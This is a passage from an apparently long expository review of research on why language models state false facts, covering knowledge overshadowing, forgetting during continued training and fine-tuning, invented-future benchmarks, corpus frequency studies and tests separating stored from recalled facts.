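A model can also get a fact wrong because its training data contain a similar fact more often. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), and show that it can happen even if every training statement is true. In their later work, the Qwen chat model answered "Yoshua Bengio" when asked for a very famous African machine learning researcher. Bengio is famous in the field, but he is not African.

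In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on random token sequences. The sequences came in pairs that shared some tokens but differed in one part and in the answer, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One version of each pair was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The researchers measured the effect by dividing how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt by how often it gave that answer to the common prompt.

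This relative hallucination rate, *R*, rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, *P*:

*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*₀)

Here *α* and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the results. Under the formula, doubling the ratio from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as much to the rate as doubling it from 50:1 to 100:1. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

The rate also rose with the length of the shared text relative to the part that distinguished the two prompts, and with model size. There is evidence that larger models can store more, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they are also better at compressing what they learn, which can merge a rare fact into a common pattern. The experiment covered only pairs that compete in this way, so it does not show that larger models make more errors overall.

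When Zhang and colleagues used the formula to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about invented facts, the predictions were off by 8% on average. The formula is harder to apply to a real corpus, because nobody can count every way the text expresses each of two competing facts.

Overshadowing is partly a recall failure, because at least some of the rare answers were already in the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that compares the model's probabilities with and without the neglected word, then favours the tokens that this word makes more likely. On their synthetic test, the method raised Mistral-7B's share of correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5% without any further training.

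It could also produce outdated answers. In the earlier example of a club with ten years of reports about its old coach and two years about the new one, the old name appears about five times as often, and the two sets of reports share most of their wording. The formula suggests that a model would sometimes give the old name even though the new one is in the data. Zhang and colleagues did not test facts that change over time, but their result fits Elbadry and colleagues' finding that Gemma-2-9B often named a former office-holder when the successor had taken over before the cutoff.

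### Training on one month after another

Training data also differ in their end date, and the simplest way to update a model is to keep training it on newer text. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for this approach. It divides web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, into 114 monthly releases totaling 2.9 trillion tokens, and the model trains on them in order. Separate tests use dated material from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and software documentation.

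Training on only the newest pages significantly reduced performance on pages from older months. To prevent this, the researchers had to mix older text back in, a technique known as replay. Updating a model can therefore replace one cause of error with another. For example, the model might learn the name of a club's new coach but lose facts about a small club that no recent page mentions, even though earlier training data contained them. However, performance on a month of web pages is an average over many kinds of text, so the drop does not show how many facts a model lost or whether it would confabulate about them.

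Zucchet and colleagues ran a small version of the same experiment, training a network on successive groups of made-up people. The network learned each new group more easily as training went on, but it forgot earlier groups much faster than it learned new ones.

However, the network sometimes remembered the second-to-last group better than the last when the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters, became very small towards the end of training. A large model trained on months of text in chronological order, with the learning rate reduced in the same way, might therefore learn little from the final months before its reported cutoff. Shuffling text from all dates together would avoid this problem.

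### New facts added after pretraining

Fine-tuning on new facts can lead to new errors, even though it seems like an inexpensive way to fill gaps and replace outdated information. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on questions and answers, varying the share of examples that contained facts the models did not already know. They then tested the models on questions without giving them any supporting text.

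The model learned the unfamiliar examples much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Most of the harm would therefore come late in fine-tuning, once the model begins to fit the unfamiliar examples. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

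An experiment like this depends on correctly sorting facts into known and unknown. If researchers sort them by asking the model questions, they will label some stored facts as unknown because the model fails to recall them.

The increase in hallucination could have at least two causes. Fine-tuning might teach the model a habit of answering confidently when it has no basis for an answer, or learning new facts might damage its knowledge of old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work relevant to the first possibility. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it cannot answer, its response resembles the answers that accompanied unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those answers were confident and the model had no basis for them, its later answers would also be confident and baseless. Sun and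 colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, it also becomes more likely to produce the words of that fact's answer in unrelated contexts.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* accepts that new knowledge can cause hallucinations, but criticises earlier studies for mixing types of knowledge and for testing mainly question answering without supporting text. Its experiments separate these types and cover other tasks. An overall relationship between new facts and errors may therefore hide differences between kinds of facts.

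Zucchet and colleagues provide evidence for the second possibility, damage to old facts. They took a network that had learned about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the network recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

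Fine-tuning the network on people it had already seen caused no such collapse, so the unfamiliar facts caused the damage, not the further training itself. The pattern of attention, the mechanism that carries information from a person's name to where the model predicts the answer, remained stable. A much simpler network with no attention showed the same forgetting when it learned new pairs of names and values. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that new associations mostly disrupt those stored in the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table.

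Both explanations can be true at once. If fine-tuning damages stored facts, a model can give wrong answers about subjects its training data covered well, and someone who sees only the answer might mistake the error for a gap in that data. If fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering, the stored facts may be intact, and the additional errors will appear mainly on questions the model could never have answered correctly.

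### An invented future

Real events work poorly in these experiments because they soon enter the training data of newer models. Some researchers instead teach a model false statements, for example that the United Kingdom is part of Oceania, but these conflict with what the model has already learned about the country. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoid both problems by using invented future events. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, covers 41 connected sets of events between 2030 and 2035, including natural disasters, a British general election and a football World Cup. Language models generated the events, and human annotators checked them for consistency, which took about 350 hours in all.

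Zheng and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on this future with a method they call Synapse. Each model trains first on invented news articles, then on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. When the model should know the fact, the preferred reply is the correct answer, and the rejected one is outdated, invented or an unnecessary abstention. When the model could not know the answer, the preferred reply is an abstention and the rejected one is invented. The researchers can therefore control both what the model has seen and how readily it answers.

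After training on 542 facts, the models correctly answered 65% to 79% of questions about the events. In a smaller experiment with 150 facts, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on articles alone and varied the number of articles per event. The model answered 45% of questions correctly with one article and 71% with six, but adding only a second article did not help. The effect of repetition seen in small models trained on biographies therefore also appears in a much larger model, although the extra articles added varied wording as well as repetition.

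Exact numbers remained difficult for Synapse. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a method that leaves the parameters unchanged and puts the relevant facts in the prompt. In about 64% of the cases where the prompt method did better, the answer was a number, such as a typhoon's wind speed. A model can therefore learn from an article that an event happened without retaining its details.

The experiment also measured how training affected the models' older knowledge and how often they abstained. The table gives accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about real-world facts, and the share of 258 unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. "Events only" means training on the invented events and the related reply pairs. The last column gives results with added general training data unrelated to the events.

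| Model | Test | Before training | Events only | Events and general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA accuracy | 33.0% | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Abstention | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | PopQA accuracy | 19.7% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Abstention | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | PopQA accuracy | 19.9% | 17.6% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Abstention | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

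Training on events alone reduced accuracy on older facts in all three models, though only slightly in OLMo. This agrees with the earlier evidence that training on new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. Two of the models also abstained less often, even though 40% of the event pairs taught abstention. The general data restored Llama's abstention rate but reversed only a small part of OLMo's decline.

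Zheng and colleagues also measured how training changed the probability a model assigned to 151 historical facts it already knew well. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs lowered the probability of about 95% of them, compared with 69% for Synapse. A fact can become less likely and still be the model's top answer, so these figures do not mean that the model forgot most of the facts.

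The experiment with 150 facts provides the clearest evidence for a change in habit. Llama abstained on about 83% of the unanswerable questions before training and on 1.4% after training only on the news articles. It lacked the answers both times, so missing information cannot explain the change. Part of the drop may have occurred because training on articles from 2032 made the model less likely to treat 2032 as the future. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues increased the share of training examples that taught abstention from 10% to 50%. The abstention rate rose by nearly 53%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 6.2%.

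The invented timeline also let Zheng and colleagues separate two kinds of novelty that are hard to distinguish with real events. They set a fictional cutoff of December 2035 and wrote questions about other invented events that are not in the training articles. About half of these events fall between 2030 and 2035, within the period the training data supposedly cover, and the rest fall in 2036 or later. The preferred reply to a question about an earlier event is that the model has no record of it, while for a later event the preferred reply is that it took place after the cutoff.

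A model has equally little information about both kinds of event, but it can tell from the date only that it could not know about the later ones. If it confabulated more about the earlier events, this would suggest that it was using the date to decide when to abstain and could not recognise a gap within the period it had supposedly covered. Zheng and colleagues do not show whether this happens, because they report a single abstention rate that combines both kinds of event with questions about obscure details. Their models had also read about at most 41 sets of events from the fictional period of 2030 to 2035, whereas a real corpus contains text about millions of events from the years before its cutoff.

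## Tracing wrong answers back to the training corpus

Training experiments show possible causes of errors. To find the cause of an existing model's errors, researchers search its training corpus and count how often the text supports the right answer or the wrong one. Most commercial models' corpora are unpublished, so researchers studying those models have to search a substitute that may differ from the real one.

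### Counting a fact's support

The same fact can be worded in many ways, so researchers count a simpler proxy that should rise and fall with the number of times the fact appears in the text.

One method uses an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. To estimate the support for Dante's birth in Florence, researchers count the documents that mention both. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, applied this method to 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The method therefore overcounts,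 since a page about Dante's exile from Florence would count even if it never mentioned his birth. It can also undercount, because the linker misidentifies some names.

Exact search looks for strings of words instead. With a suitable index, a program can quickly count any n-gram (a run of *n* tokens) in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. Exact search misses paraphrases and returns coincidental matches. One question in *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) asks who Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about. The listed answer is Rihanna, and the search found her name in a document about Icelandic musicians. The researchers had a language model check whether each matching passage answered the question, and about a tenth of the questions with a match had only coincidental ones.

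Alternative names make both methods less reliable. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Pythia-12B for David Guetta's occupation, which it correctly gave as DJ. When they used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". Counting mentions of both names together can overstate what the model has learned about Jack Back, but counting only one name misses text about the same man.

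The easiest method is to estimate how much text about a subject the corpus contains from the subject's popularity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page instead of searching the corpus, partly because developers do not release the corpora of models such as GPT-3. Page views measure readers' interest, so a singer who became famous after the cutoff may have many views but little text in the corpus. They also measure interest in the subject as a whole, so a footballer's page may have millions of views even though hardly any document mentions where he went to school.

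### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal and colleagues were among the first to relate a large model's answers to counts from its own training corpus. They tested two families of models with public corpora, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the trivia questions whose subject and answer appeared together in about ten documents, and more than 55% of those whose subject and answer appeared together in about 10,000. All the models showed a similar trend.

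The number of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, also predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions for which fewer than five documents mentioned both. A model trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence can therefore still lack what it needs to connect them if few documents mention both.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at the accuracy of human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training corpus, so these questions were not harder for someone with the information.

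The researchers then tested causation by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on C4, a large collection of web pages, and once on C4 with some documents removed. To choose which to remove, they took 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many such documents. On questions that had few, both models did badly and differed little.

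This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, including other text about the same subjects, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The comparison is also least informative about rare facts, because accuracy can't fall much on questions the model already gets wrong.

The main analysis covers facts with little support in the training data, not facts missing from it, because Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero, suspecting linking errors. Their prompts began with several example questions and answers, which encouraged the model to answer, so low accuracy mostly reflected wrong answers rather than abstentions.

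Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to include more questions about obscure subjects than existing tests did. Its roughly 14,000 questions are based on 16 types of fact from Wikidata. Accuracy rose with the subject's page views for almost every type. The correlation was about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3. The main exceptions were facts that a model could guess, such as a country or a sport. Models often answered "red" to questions about colours. A correct answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the fact.

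### Larger models and supplied text

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts accurately. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size (*R*² = 0.98). Extrapolating from this trend, they concluded that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵, which is still more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

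The two studies found different benefits from model size. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did substantially better on rare facts. But on the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and GPT-3 scored 19%. The results may differ because the studies used different standards for rarity. Natural Questions covers things that people searched for, and a fact with 90 documents still counted as rare, while PopQA includes subjects that hardly anyone looks up.

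The extrapolation also assumes that developers change only a model's size and keep the same corpus and training method. Later results suggest that this assumption did not hold. GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, scored 35% on the whole of PopQA, while Llama-3.1-8B, about a twentieth of the size, scored 33% in tests by Zheng and colleagues. However, the other two models in those tests scored much lower, and the two studies may have used different prompts and scoring. The scores also cover popular subjects as well as obscure ones. These results therefore show that parameter count alone is a poor predictor of accuracy, but not how far later models have exceeded the extrapolation for rare facts. Outsiders cannot compare the leading commercial models with the extrapolation without knowing their corpora and sizes.

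Supplying the missing text had a much larger effect. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. With the passage supplied, accuracy was slightly lower for facts that appeared in more training documents, as it had been for the human annotators. A keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also helped at every level of rarity, although it was somewhat less likely to find the right passage for rare facts.

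In Mallen and colleagues' tests, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph did better on the 4,000 least popular questions than GPT-3 did without one. These results suggest that missing information causes many of the errors, since the same models answer correctly when the information is supplied. But retrieved text sometimes made large models less accurate about popular subjects, because it led them to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly without it.

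### Starting from the wrong answer

Document counts predict which questions a model will get wrong, but they do not explain why it gives one wrong answer instead of another. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, began with the wrong answers themselves. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, checked about 150,000 responses automatically, and searched training corpora for a selection of the errors. They divided these errors into three types:

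- **Type A:** the correct fact is in the corpus.
- **Type B:** a false statement is in the corpus, or a statement that is true only in its original context.
- **Type C:** the corpus contains neither.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. For example, a corpus may contain news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii as well as conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya.

In one task, models wrote Python programs to solve problems from the programming site Stack Overflow. Programs often import packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Ravichander and colleagues checked each imported name against the official Python package index and searched a corpus for any that were not listed.

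| Model | Corpus searched | Unlisted names found in it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The researchers classed the names they found as Type B errors. They read some of the matching documents and found several possible explanations. Some names referred to files within a single project, parts of another package, or packages that their developers had since retired. In such cases the text was accurate, but the model used the name where it did not apply.

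The percentages probably overstate how many errors came from the corpus. The unlisted names include "container" and "my_class", which would turn up in almost any large collection of text about programming. Others may not be errors, since a program can import "rest_framework", for example, although the index lists the package as "djangorestframework". The numbers are also small, with only 25 names for GPT-4, so differences between models mean little.

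By contrast, invented meetings between historical figures rarely had a possible source in the corpus. The prompts asked about a "famous meeting" between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and classed them as Type B if any document in the corpus mentioned both people. Even a list of famous Europeans that included both names would have counted. These meetings are therefore good examples of confabulation. Models differed in how often they accepted the false premise, with OLMo going along with 66% of the prompts and GPT-4 with almost none.

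In this task, Type A meant that the corpus gave both people's dates of birth and death alongside their names. These dates were enough to show that the meeting was impossible, but the corpus contained no account of a meeting for the model to recall.

In a third task, models had to answer whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no, but models often answered yes and named a senator. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 of these errors and found that the corpus commonly contained a Wikipedia article giving the named senator's real education, which made the errors Type A.

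These errors show that a model can state something false even when the truth is in its training data. But it is unclear whether the models had forgotten where a senator studied. To answer correctly, a model had to go through a state's senators and check each one's education, so faulty reasoning could also be responsible. The form of the question may have encouraged a "yes" too.

Some errors had little to do with the training corpus. When the more reliable models summarised news articles, 83 of the 100 false statements that the researchers examined came from misreading the article in the prompt.

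The three types do not correspond exactly to missing, outdated and new information. Type C could include both missing and new information. An outdated answer would usually be Type B, because the old statement was true in its original context. It would also be Type A if the corpus contained the newer fact. The retired packages are the closest examples of outdated information in these results. A search that ignored dates would classify a club's former coach and a false rumour about its coach the same way.

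### When the corpus is only a substitute

Of the models in the table, only OLMo had a published training corpus. For the Llama models, Ravichander and colleagues searched C4 as a possible source, and for the GPT models they searched OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit.

Work by Kandpal and colleagues offers some support for using another corpus as a substitute for a model's training data. They counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five corpora, and the rank correlations between the corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is common in one large web corpus is therefore usually common in another. A researcher can use a substitute corpus to compare common facts with rare ones, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular statement was absent from the model's training data.

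OpenWebText contains 39 gigabytes of text, compared with 825 for the Pile, the corpus used to train GPT-Neo. If a package name is missing from OpenWebText, it could easily have appeared elsewhere in GPT-4's training data. Finding the name in OpenWebText is better evidence, because GPT-4 may have been trained on the same page, but it does not prove that the page caused the error. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on rarely covered knowledge, also describes its findings as associations because it measured exposure in a public corpus that might differ from each model's own training data.

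### Does frequency still predict errors?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 search the pretraining corpora of fully open models. Most still find that models make more errors about rare facts, but the strength of the relationship depends on the model and on what the researchers count.

Gu and colleagues studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five, except in the smallest models, which answered almost nothing correctly. The best models gave an exactly correct answer to only about 25% of the Natural Questions that the corpus could answer. A mid-sized model was right on about 20% of Natural Questions when a search of the corpus found support, and on 0.8% when it found none. Some unsupported questions were unfair, such as one about who won "last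 year's" basketball championship, so missing documents may not explain the whole difference.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 to compare names that appear exactly once in the corpus with very common ones. They wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages that contained those names. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of the questions correctly for names that appeared once and 87% for common names. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68% and 92% correctly.

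These results are not comparable with Kandpal and colleagues' because the model only had to choose from four options. If it guessed at random whenever it could not recall the answer, a score of 54% would mean that it recalled about 38% of the answers, and 68% would mean about 58%. The true shares could be lower, since some wrong options may have been easy to rule out. Models nevertheless appear to learn something from a single mention, and larger models learn more. However, exact search may have missed mentions under other names, so some subjects may have appeared more than once. The researchers also argue that models store many of these facts but fail to express them.

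The relationship is weaker in Nishida and colleagues' results. In OLMo 2, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of a subject's frequency was 0.21 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.15 for the one with 32 billion. Correlations across individual questions tend to look small. If accuracy were 25% on half the questions and 55% on the other half, the correlation would be only about 0.31. Their method may also have lowered the correlation, since they counted mentions of the subject without checking for the answer and searched only a 10% sample of OLMo 2's corpus.

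Among the OLMo 2 models, the correlation was lowest in the largest, whereas Mallen and colleagues found stronger correlations in larger models. Both results could be right. A very weak model gets almost everything wrong, so frequency makes little difference, as with the smallest nanochat models. As models improve, they learn common facts first, and the correlation rises. Once they start learning rare facts too, it should fall again. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the rise within a single model. Across versions of OLMo saved during pretraining, the link between frequency and correct recall appeared early and then strengthened.

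Counting word sequences predicts wrong answers much less well than counting facts. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched nearly all of the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models and counted sequences of up to five tokens taken from each question. When one right and one wrong answer were chosen at random, the question behind the right answer had the higher count about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability that the model gave to its own answer was a better predictor.

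In one example, a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, the sequences include "on Feb 21", which appears about 29,000 times in the corpus. Most of those passages probably have nothing to do with Marx or Engels, so the count is a poor measure of how often the corpus names them.

A complete search of the pretraining corpus can still miss text that a model encountered later. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes models that became more likely to repeat errors they had generated during post-training. In one training run, the model's score on 1,955 questions based on its own hallucinations rose from about 65 to 75. Part of the rise came before the model had generated those hallucinations, so repetition does not explain all of it. If the pretraining corpus contained neither the correct fact nor the false one, a researcher relying on the search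 would class such an error as Type C, even though the model had encountered the false statement during training.

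## Testing whether a fact is missing or stored but not recalled

Document counts show how many chances a model had to learn a fact, but not whether it learned it. To test this, Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion, asked a model questions about a fact and also had it complete a passage that had probably taught it the fact. If the model can complete the passage but can't answer the questions, it has stored the fact but fails to recall it. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters and training data are secret.

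### Two kinds of test

Each fact in their benchmark, WikiProfile, connects two things named in a Wikipedia passage. For example, according to one passage, three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The researchers cut the passage off just before Paterson's name and use the remaining text in two encoding tasks. In one, the model continues the unfinished sentence. In the other, the researchers replace that sentence with a question about the bassist's name, because a model trained as an assistant might continue the sentence sensibly without naming anyone. They turn thinking off in both tasks so that the model has less opportunity to work out an answer it has not stored.

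The model then answers four knowledge questions about the same fact without seeing the passage. Two are direct questions that ask, in different words, who the bassist was. The other two are reverse questions that give Paterson's name and ask which band he helped to form.

The model answers each question eight times. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other", a category that includes abstentions. The grade for question *q* counts only the correct answers, *c*, and the incorrect ones, *i*:

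*g*(*q*) = *c*/(*c* + *i*)

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one encoding task. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions, which it answers once with thinking off and once with thinking on. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
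- **Recall failure:** the model encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model does not encode the fact but knows it with thinking.

Abstentions do not lower the grade, so a model that answered correctly once and declined seven times would score 1. Partial answers and "other" replies made up less than 5% of the total, so a low grade usually means that the model kept giving wrong answers. The prompts included an instruction to give only the answer, which may have discouraged abstention.

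### The Oasis example

To illustrate the problem, Calderon and colleagues use the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The counts below are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or other | Grade without thinking | Grade with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the passage | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | not tested |
| Answer with the passage | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | not tested |
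| Where did Oasis first play? | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Same question, reworded | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Which band first played at the Boardwalk? | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Same question, reworded | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

This model encodes the fact, since either of the first two grades would be enough. Without thinking, it fails both reverse questions, so by this definition it does not know the fact, even though it usually answers correctly when asked where Oasis first played. With thinking, it passes all four questions, so its profile is recall with thinking. If it had answered the last question correctly only four times out of eight, its grade on that question would have been 0.5 and its profile would have been recall failure.

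If the model had failed both encoding tasks but still answered correctly with thinking, the result would have counted as inference without encoding. It might have inferred the answer by recalling that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

### What the models stored and what they recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models, including Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

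| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they encoded but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With thinking, this share fell to 11–12%. The newer GPT-5.2 encoded only 92%, but it had encoded and failed to recall more than 70% of the facts it did not know.

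In small models, most failures came from missing facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Recall failures rose from 13% in the smaller model to 32% in the larger one, because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones, even when a model had encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. When it answered without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. They conclude that leading models have stored most rare facts but struggle to retrieve them. If so, the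 link between accuracy and document counts reflects both whether a model learned a fact and how easily it can recall it.

The models failed reverse questions more often than direct ones, a weakness known as the reversal curse. When GPT-5 answered without thinking, it passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce. Earlier researchers had often taken the reversal curse to mean that models learn a fact in only one direction.

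### How much depends on the scoring

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. This difference alone can make the gap between popular and rare facts much larger for knowledge than for encoding. Suppose a model has a 93% chance of passing any task or question about a popular fact and a 77% chance for a rare one, whether or not it sees the passage. If the results are independent, the model encodes 1 − 0.07² = 99.5% of popular facts and 1 − 0.23² = 94.7% of rare ones. It knows 0.93⁴ = 75% of popular facts and 0.77⁴ = 35% of rare ones. The gap is 5 percentage points for encoding and 40 for knowledge, even though recalling a fact is no harder in this example than completing its passage.

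In real results, a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly. This dependence shrinks the effect, but a narrow encoding gap next to a wide recall gap is still weak evidence that rare facts are especially hard to recall. A fairer test would compare answers to a single direct question with and without its passage.

The strict definition of knowledge also makes recall failures look more common than they would be for most users. For 40–50% of the facts counted as unknown, the larger models failed only the reverse questions. Someone who asks who played bass in a band would not notice that the model can't name the band when given the bassist. But GPT-5 also failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts it had encoded, so reverse questions do not explain all the recall failures.

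The passage might also help a model guess. For example, a passage about a young Manchester band narrows down where the band could have played, so a model could name the right club without having learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing facts that the passage did not make easy to guess. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages rarely let a model that knew little guess the answer. A larger model can make better guesses, but the leading models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the threshold to 0.99, which requires every graded answer to be correct. Guesses would rarely be that consistent. Testing models on passages about events after their cutoff would estimate guessing directly, since every correct answer would be a guess.

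The effect of thinking offers some independent support. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models had not known without it, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This is expected if thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. However, the models may also have been closer to passing on encoded facts, for example by missing only one of the four questions, in which case any small improvement would recover more of them.

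Calderon and colleagues also considered whether thinking merely produces more varied answers, one of which is sometimes right. If so, thinking should rarely make a model consistently right. Thinking made correct answers more consistent in the models trained to think, but less consistent in the Gemma models, which were only prompted to work step by step. More varied guessing may therefore explain the Gemma models' gains.

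These results don't show what share of all confabulations come from recall failure. The tested facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to include in training data. Even the least visited of these pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article, unlike a regional club's coach or a company's internal figures. Calderon and colleagues also excluded facts that change. If a fact has changed, a model might complete an old passage with the old name. This would show that it had stored the old fact, but not whether it had stored the current one. Adding a date to the question might then lead the model to give the newer name.

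### Why thinking brings a fact back

Most questions in these tests need no chain of reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose thinking can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so any improvement must come from how it uses them.

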